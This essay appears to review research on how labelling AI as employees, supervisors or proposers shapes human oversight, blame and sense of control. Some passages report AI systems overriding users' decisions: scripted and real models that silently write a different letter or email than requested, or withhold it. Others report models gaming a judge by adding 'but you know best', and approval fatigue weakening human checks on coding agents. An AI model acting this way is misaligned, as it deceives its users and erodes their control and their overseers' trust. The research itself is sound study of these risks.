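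Even if the subgroup result is real, it doesn't show that adding an AI agent to a chart makes people check less carefully. The researchers randomized which introduction each respondent read, but not which companies had AI on their charts. Those companies tended to be larger, and their respondents tended to be less senior. About 43% were managers rather than directors or executives, compared with 30% elsewhere. The tests of alternative explanations didn't cover seniority.

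Wiles and colleagues suggest that the label "AI employee" affects people only if they find the idea credible. People who already see AI agents listed beside human colleagues can take ALEX-3 seriously, while others may treat the title as a gimmick. This is plausible, and if so, the effect could spread as the practice becomes more common.

The introductions also differed in more than the label. The finance managers in the AI tool group read that they had "recently started using" the tool and had drafted the documents themselves with it. The AI employee, ALEX-3, had been on the team for six months and had done the drafting. People may check a new tool more carefully than an established one, or their own drafts more carefully than someone else's, regardless of the label. To isolate the label's effect, an experimenter could write "ALEX-3, your AI tool" in one version and "ALEX-3, your AI employee"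 in the other, and keep the rest of the introduction the same.

Much of the public discussion leaves out these doubts. Krass does explain in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* that the differences were insignificant overall and large only in the subgroup. But *AI agents are not your “coworkers”* (O’Donnell, 2026) reports that people caught 18% fewer errors when an AI employee had supposedly done the work, as if this applied to everyone. A summary of *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026), an article by members of the research team, presents the result the same way.

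In *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, Rogelberg (2026) also presents the result as general, and adds that participants in the AI employee group worried more about losing their jobs to AI. But in the March 2026 draft by Wiles and colleagues, which they label preliminary, the experiment had no detectable effect on job insecurity. In the survey, managers did worry more at companies whose leaders talked about AI as a teammate, but this was a correlation, and such companies may give people other reasons to worry.

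### An AI employee is not treated like a human one

The managers in the subgroup treated ALEX-3 differently from a human employee. When they thought a human employee had written the documents, their F1 score was, if anything, slightly higher than with the AI tool, and they asked for another review less often. Wiles and colleagues conclude that managers treat AI employees as a category separate from both tools and human workers.

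One possible reason is that finding a human employee's mistakes can improve their future work as well as the document. A manager who notices that Alex keeps using last year's figures can explain the problem, and Alex may learn from it. Managers in the experiment were more willing to coach the author when it was a human than when it was an AI tool, and calling the AI an employee made no clear difference. They may have seen less point in studying the AI's errors because they didn't expect to train it.

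An AI agent also can't be held responsible for mistakes in the way a human employee can. Krass describes a manager whose organisation has an AI agent called Kevin, and whose colleagues respond to errors by asking why Kevin made a mistake. A company can retrain, discipline or dismiss a human employee, but Kropp, one of the researchers, told Rogelberg that nobody can hire or fire an AI, and that some person has to answer for the process it is part of. If colleagues blame Kevin, there may be nobody with a reason to prevent the next mistake.

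For invoice 4417, "Alex, your AI accounts clerk, has drafted this entry" sounds friendlier than "Draft entry from the payables software" but might be a worse choice. According to Rogelberg, managers often hope that such names will help staff accept AI. In the experiment, calling the AI an employee didn't make people more eager to adopt it, but it did make them more comfortable with the idea of managing one. About 58% of the AI tool group said they would be comfortable doing so, compared with about 69% of the AI employee group.

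### When the AI is the boss

ALEX-3 ranked below the managers, but an AI that assigns invoices ranks above the employee, at least for that decision. Saunderson and Nejat reported in 2021 that a robot presented as a peer persuaded people more than one presented as an authority. If the same applies to software, people might agree more with an AI that "proposes" than with one that "assigns", partly because "proposes" provokes less reactance. But a more persuasive AI could also lead people to accept its mistakes.

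Four online experiments, with 1,701 participants in total, tested whether people would follow a harmful order from an AI supervisor. In the first, participants imagined being an HR officer at a company that had to cut employees' salaries by up to $5,000 each. Their supervisor, who controlled their appraisals and promotions, was either an AI program called CompNet or a human called Alex Davie. Participants first recommended a cut for Jamie Williams, a single parent with a two-year-old child. The supervisor then told them to cut the salary by $4,151, saying that single parents were likely to be absent more often, and participants gave a second recommendation.

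The researchers measured how far people moved towards the order:

Adherence = (final cut − first cut) ÷ (ordered cut − first cut)

A score of 0 means the order made no difference, and 1 means the participant obeyed it fully. The average score was 0.24 with the AI supervisor and 0.31 with the human supervisor. For someone who started at $1,000, those scores would mean ending at $1,756 and about $1,977.

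The second and third experiments used spoken orders and varied how the researchers described the supervisor. In the fourth, the supervisor told participants to recommend a very low bonus for someone because that person was a single parent. Participants believed the bonus was for a real person, but nobody actually lost any money.

| | Adherence to AI supervisor | Adherence to human supervisor |
|---|---|---|
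| Experiment 1: salary cut | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Experiment 2: salary cut, ordinary AI | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Experiment 2: salary cut, humanlike AI | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Experiment 3: salary cut, capable and caring human | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Experiment 3: salary cut, less capable and caring human | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Experiment 4: bonus | 0.29 | 0.40 |

People followed the AI supervisor less than the human in every experiment, except when the human seemed poor at planning and empathy. In the second experiment, the researchers gave one AI a human name, a natural voice and supposed emotions. Participants thought it had more of a mind than the ordinary AI, but they followed its order no more closely. The researchers had expected them to obey it more.

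In the earlier experiments by Barlas and Tausch, people's sense of control or autonomy hardly depended on whether a human or a machine gave them instructions, but following those instructions hurt nobody. People may feel equally constrained by a human and an AI but be less willing to harm someone on the AI's orders than on a human's.

The result is only partly reassuring, because participants who had an AI supervisor still moved about a quarter of the way towards a discriminatory order. Their lower score also doesn't prove that they were better at recognising a bad order. All the orders were unethical, so the experiments can't separate better judgement from a general reluctance to obey AI. An employee with that reluctance might ignore a correct instruction to hold a fraudulent payment. Researchers would have to include reasonable orders to tell the two apart.

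The experiments also compared a human supervisor with an AI supervisor. They didn't compare an AI called a supervisor with the same AI called a tool, which is the choice a designer faces. A person might move further towards $4,151 when the figure comes from an "AI supervisor" with power over promotions than when it comes from a "salary calculator". Or she might move less, because she resents the supervisor or assumes the calculator is neutral.

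### Who feels responsible and who gets the blame

Wiles and colleagues found that some managers took less responsibility when they thought an AI employee had done the work. In experiments published in 2026, however, people held a human more responsible when the human's teammate was an AI. These findings are compatible because the managers were dividing up responsibility for documents they had reviewed themselves, whereas the participants in the 2026 experiments were judging someone else.

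People have a motive to share the blame for their own mistakes, and they can shift some of it to an AI employee. An outside observer has no such motive, and one who thinks software can't be responsible for anything can blame only the human.

The comparisons also differ. Wiles and colleagues mainly compared an AI employee with an AI tool, while the other experiments compared an AI teammate with a human one. When Wiles and colleagues compared an AI employee with a human one, managers in organisations without AI on a chart took slightly more responsibility for the AI employee's documents. This agrees with the findings on observers, although the difference could easily be due to chance. Managers took less responsibility for the AI employee's work only in organisations with AI on a chart.

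The employee who approves invoice 4417 might therefore feel that Alex, the AI clerk, made the error, while her manager thinks that she did. The bankers in Lee and colleagues' study had a related problem when they had to answer to customers for an automated system's decisions. The label could make the employee's problem worse by encouraging her to relax about something others will still blame her for.

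Companies don't seem to have settled who should answer for such errors. Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* reports a Wharton School survey that asked more than 1,000 business leaders who should answer for an AI agent's serious mistake. About a quarter chose the employee using the agent, about a quarter chose that employee's manager, and about a quarter chose the risk team. Roughly one in ten chose the vendor, and a similar number didn't know.

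Managers may also watch workers more closely when those workers use AI. HealthDay's *Using AI At Work Might Undermine The Boss' Trust In You* (2026) describes experiments in which participants supervised workers who wrote social media posts. The participants could accept the hours a worker reported or ask for proof. Workers who had written the posts themselves had a 68% chance of being trusted, compared with 24% for those who had used AI. The gap narrowed but didn't disappear when the organisation encouraged AI use. The participants were checking whether workers were honest about their hours, so the result doesn't show that they would find more errors in the posts.

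Wiles recommends that every AI agent have a human owner who answers for its mistakes. The notification could name that person, as in "Draft entry from the payables software. Responsible for approval: you." No one seems to have tested whether such a line improves checking, and its effect may depend heavily on whose name it contains. If it names the head of finance, who set up the software, the employee may conclude that someone else is responsible for invoice 4417.

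## Can wording make people feel in control when they are not?

A notification that ends with "Responsible for approval: you" implies that the employee decides what happens to invoice 4417. She may feel in control even if the software overrides her answer or she approves drafts without reading them. Wording that only strengthened this feeling could make her happier at work and more willing to accept blame, without reducing the number of wrong payments.

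### Feeling freer with no extra choice

In *Autonomy-supportive instructional language does not enhance skill acquisition* (2025), St. Germain, McKay and colleagues taught 156 students to stack 12 cups into pyramids and collapse them again as fast as possible. During practice, half the students heard recorded instructions that invited them to try the task, acknowledged that they might feel unsure and ended, "You are free to begin when you wish." The other half heard instructions such as "do what I tell you to do". Both groups, however, had to stack the cups in the same order and start each attempt on a signal.

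Students who heard the gentler instructions reported more autonomy, though the difference was small and barely statistically significant. A randomly chosen student from that group would report more autonomy than one from the other group about 58% of the time. The instructions had no detectable effect on how competent students felt, how much they enjoyed the task or how fast they were the next day (9.86 seconds on average, compared with 10.04). The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit to learning.

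An earlier meta-analysis found a larger effect on perceived autonomy, 0.63 standard deviations compared with 0.27. St. Germain and colleagues point out that many of the studies it covered also gave people reasons and real choices, which their own instructions did not. Wording alone may therefore create some sense of autonomy, and real choices may add to it. The two sets of instructions in their experiment also differed in much more than one verb. Cup stacking involves no advice to check, so the experiment can't show whether people who feel freer notice more errors.

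A control that does nothing can also please people. In *The Illusion of Control* (2018), Vaccaro and colleagues gave people settings for adjusting a social media feed. People were more satisfied with the feed when it had settings, whether the settings worked or changed it at random, and they often blamed themselves when the results weren't what they expected. The study tested settings rather than wording, and satisfaction isn't the same as a sense of control. It is also hard to tell whether a setting has improved a feed. But an employee would soon realise that the "return to queue" button did nothing if it sent invoice 4417 back to her an hour later.

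In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to forecast students' test scores and offered them an imperfect algorithm's forecasts. People were much more likely to use the algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts a little, and the size of the adjustment allowed hardly mattered. The experiment didn't vary wording, and the participants' control was slight but real. Still, it suggests that a company could increase reliance on the payables assistant by letting employees change a minor detail, such as the payment date. That would be useful when the draft is right, but if the account number is wrong, being able to change the date might only make the employee more comfortable about accepting the draft.

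### Approving a different decision

People can have the final say and still send something they didn't ask for. *When History Overrides Intent* reports an experiment in which 360 people imagined investing $10,000 in a startup and writing a letter with an AI assistant to attract other investors. After a major investor pulled out, they decided to withdraw their own money and told the assistant to write a letter cancelling the investment.

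The assistant wrote the cancellation letter for one group. For another, it wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, without pointing out the change. In four other groups, it questioned the decision or offered its opinion before writing anything. Everyone could send the letter, ask for changes or hold it back. The assistant's replies were all scripted.

| What the assistant did | Sent a cancellation letter | Sent a suspension letter | Sent nothing | Rating of how much it questioned their decision (out of 7) |
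|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the cancellation letter | 88% | 0% | 12% | 2.5 |
| Wrote a suspension letter instead | 12% | 75% | 13% | 2.6 |
| Questioned the decision or offered an opinion first (range of four groups) | 47% to 61% | 0% | 39% to 53% | 4.0 to 5.0 |

People who received the wrong letter were hardly more likely to think the assistant had questioned their decision than people who received the right one, and no more likely to say it had tried to change their mind. The assistants that objected openly seemed more intrusive, but everyone who then sent a letter sent the one they had asked for.

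Some of the people who sent the suspension letter may have been happy with it. Afterwards, 34 of the 45 said suspending the investment was what they wanted, and the other 11 still wanted to cancel. Among people whose assistant did as they asked, 43% also said later that they would rather suspend, so many people were already unsure. The experiment can't show who noticed the change before clicking "send".

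For the employee, the equivalent would be asking the assistant to reject invoice 4417 and getting a polite email to the supplier that only delays payment. A button marked "Approve and send" would give her real authority over the email, but she would need to know that it differed from what she asked for. The message "I have written a delay instead of a rejection" would help her more than a softer verb would.

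### Proposals that people approve without deciding

The word "proposes" implies that someone will consider the proposal. AI coding agents often ask for permission before running a command, and users' responses provide some evidence of whether people consider such requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of them. Anthropic was explaining why it was replacing most of these requests with an automatic safety check, so it had an interest in showing that human approval works badly.

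As with the draft invoices, the approval rate alone doesn't measure how well people are checking, because most of the commands may be safe. To find out, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one permission request in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after seeing 50 or more requests. Anthropic gives no figure for how often they refused safe commands, so they may have become worse at recognising danger or may have refused less of everything. They were also working in a test environment, where mistakes had no consequences for them. People might take more care with their own files, though the testers knew someone was evaluating them.

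Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a type of command, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. These users apparently found being asked more of a nuisance than a form of control.

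Yet the same product's users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before it starts work, compared with 3% of its commands. They can refuse both, so the right to refuse doesn't explain the difference. A plan may be easier to judge because it describes what the agent intends to achieve, and people probably see fewer plans than commands. Plans may also be wrong more often, or users may reject them as a routine way of asking for changes. Whatever the reason, users who reject this many plans are making decisions about them, but it is much less clear that they are making decisions about commands.

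An accounts department could have its AI assistant ask for fewer, broader approvals. Instead of proposing 40 entries a day, the assistant might propose a rule, such as paying a regular supplier's bills automatically when they match the purchase order, and ask about the exceptions. The employee would have less control over each invoice but might think harder about the rule. However, one bad rule could let through many wrong payments.

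### When people ask to be told what to do

Some people hand over decisions because they want an answer. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this behaviour in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from a week in December 2025. They used AI models to rate whether each conversation risked distorting the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. A conversation risked distorting actions if the user might act against their own values because they had left a personal decision to the AI.

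The rating instructions distinguish recommendations, such as "You might consider", from directives, such as "You need to", "You must" and "You should". They count "I would strongly advise" as a directive even though it sounds like an opinion. If a user keeps asking what to do and Claude keeps naming specific actions, the instructions treat the decision as delegated, even if Claude phrases its answers as suggestions. Under these instructions, a person keeps full agency only by actively making decisions, and being able in theory to reject the advice isn't enough.

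Severe cases of each kind of distortion risk occurred in 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. When people risked acting against their values, Claude gave them complete scripts, such as a text message to a partner, more often than direct commands. A message that someone can copy and send leaves them little to decide, even if the AI offers it politely.

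In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with at least a moderate risk received a thumbs-up more often than average. But conversations in which users had visibly acted against their own values received much lower ratings than average. Users expressed regret in many of these, and some who had sent messages drafted by Claude said things like "it wasn't me".

Asking people whether they are satisfied with advice is therefore a poor way to measure whether it leaves them in control, particularly before they have seen its results. But the ratings don't show that people preferred the advice because it took decisions away from them. People who choose to rate a conversation may not be typical, and they never saw an alternative reply that left more of the decision to them.

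Sharma and colleagues also ran a separate test in which an AI model judged whether replies would disempower users. They found that its verdicts on identical advice sometimes differed only because one reply added something like "but you know best". Models trained to get good ratings from such a judge might learn to add the phrase and still make people's decisions for them.

None of this applies directly to invoice 4417. Under the rating instructions, routine work counts as harmless unless it involves personal values or serious ethical judgements, which most bookkeeping doesn't. The instructions would be more relevant if the employee asked the assistant whether to report a colleague who had approved a suspicious payment.

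### Whose decision is it?

Someone who reads every recommendation may still contribute little to the decision. *Owning Decisions* (Zeiser, 2024) distinguishes being accountable for a decision, being able to justify it, and having it express one's own values. Philosophers call the last of these attributability, and it concerns whose decision it was. For example, a manager can take the blame for an employee's choice without having made it.

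In Zeiser's example, a recruiter called Susan uses an AI tool that ranks job applicants. If she reviewed the applications herself, her choice would reflect what she values, such as team spirit, specialist skills and a balance of men and women. The tool also weighs these qualities, but Susan can't see exactly how. If she follows its ranking, she has formally made the decision and her company can hold her accountable for it. But the choice partly reflects values she has neither seen nor accepted, so in this sense it is less hers, even if the ranking contains no errors.

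One reply is that people can take advice and still make their own choice, as when someone asks a friend which job to take, thinks about the answer and agrees with it. Zeiser accepts much of this. If Susan understands and endorses the tool's values, the decision can be hers. It isn't enough for those values to match hers by luck, because she would have followed the tool even if they didn't.

A stronger reply is that Susan may not need to understand the tool's values if she has good reason to trust it, as a patient may trust a doctor without following the medical reasoning. She would then own the decision to rely on the tool, though it is less clear that she would own the choice of applicant. The disagreement is about whether a person has to endorse the reasons for a decision or only the source of the advice.

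For most invoices, trusting the source seems to be enough, since charging printer paper to office supplies doesn't express anyone's character. But if the assistant recommends paying a small supplier as late as the contract allows, following that advice puts the company's cash ahead of a business that may be struggling. An employee who clicks "accept" without realising this hasn't endorsed that priority. Zeiser regards attributability as a matter of degree and acknowledges that how much it matters depends on the decision.

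The word "suggests" formally leaves the decision with the employee but doesn't give her a reason she could endorse. If the wording is "suggests paying on day 60 to keep cash in the company", she can at least see what the assistant is prioritizing and disagree with it. Zeiser also discusses letting people adjust a tool's priorities to match their own, which might mean a setting that makes the assistant pay small suppliers early. However, the experiments on used cars and word puzzles suggest that explanations can make people less demanding without clearly improving their judgement. The employee might similarly feel she had endorsed the reason when she had only read it.

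Even descriptive output from an AI brings value judgements into the decision. Zeiser argues that people make these judgements when they build the system, by choosing what to measure, which data to use and what counts as fair. For example, before the payables assistant can flag an invoice as "unusual", someone has to decide how many honest suppliers it is acceptable to inconvenience to catch one fraud, and the employee who sees the flag doesn't see that decision.

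### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules for how their models should treat people's autonomy. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave, around five values (announced in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

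Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes an example from the spec about comparing job offers. The model may consider something the person said earlier, such as wanting predictable hours, as long as it shows the assumption and lets them correct it. This closely resembles Zeiser's requirement that people can see the values behind a recommendation. The rule covers what the model reveals and what the person can change, so a model could follow it while writing "I suggest", "I recommend" or "you should".

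The same update removed most of the spec's detailed guidance on style. OpenAI still cares about wording, since it wants models to adapt their style to each user, but the human agency value is mainly about real choice. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* (2026) reports that the company wants models to help users make their own decisions and acknowledges that current models don't yet fully live up to the spec. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar in practice to the old one and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers, so they help little with difficult cases.

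Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says Claude should respect users' right to make decisions within their own purview. If a user wants a software bug fixed in a way Claude thinks unwise, Claude may object but should then try to fix it as the user asked. The constitution also says Claude should protect people's ability to reason for themselves by offering balanced perspectives and being careful about promoting its own views. It accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, such as when someone wants code but doesn't want to learn to write it. The bug example is about whether users get what they choose, while the advice about balance is more relevant to wording, because how a model presents an option can affect how people reason about it.

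Models don't always behave as these rules would suggest. *When History Overrides Intent* also reports tests of six models, all older than OpenAI's October update. In one test, a simulated executive discussed a former employee with the model for ten rounds, then asked for a letter or announcement that contradicted the position they had reached. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote it in only 4 of 45 attempts, usually asking the executive to explain or reconsider first. GPT-5.5 wrote it every time but in nine cases made changes nobody had requested. In another test, a founder decided to keep a company private and asked for an email telling the board. GPT-5.4 wrote an email announcing a different decision in 13 of 15 attempts and withheld the email in the other two, while Claude withheld it in all 15.

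Asking someone to confirm a sudden change of mind could support their agency, especially if the decision is hard to reverse. The founder could at least see Claude's hesitation, and so could have insisted or written the email without Claude's help. GPT-5.4's emails threatened the founder's control more because they looked like the help the founder had requested.

AI developers' rules for their models also can't give an employee the final say at work. OpenAI explains in *our approach to the model spec* that it wants its models to follow instructions from OpenAI, from businesses that build on the models and from users because it values human autonomy. In an accounts department, however, it may be the business that wants invoice 4417 reviewed by five o'clock. The model can respect the employee's judgement about the draft, but only her employer can let her decline the review.

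OpenAI's honesty value might still affect the notification, since it says models should be truthful about what they know, do and are uncertain about. A model would mislead the employee if it wrote "Feel free to skip this one" when it knew that her manager would query every skipped invoice. But a payables assistant may not know how her manager reacts, and the company would have to tell it before it could describe her choice accurately.
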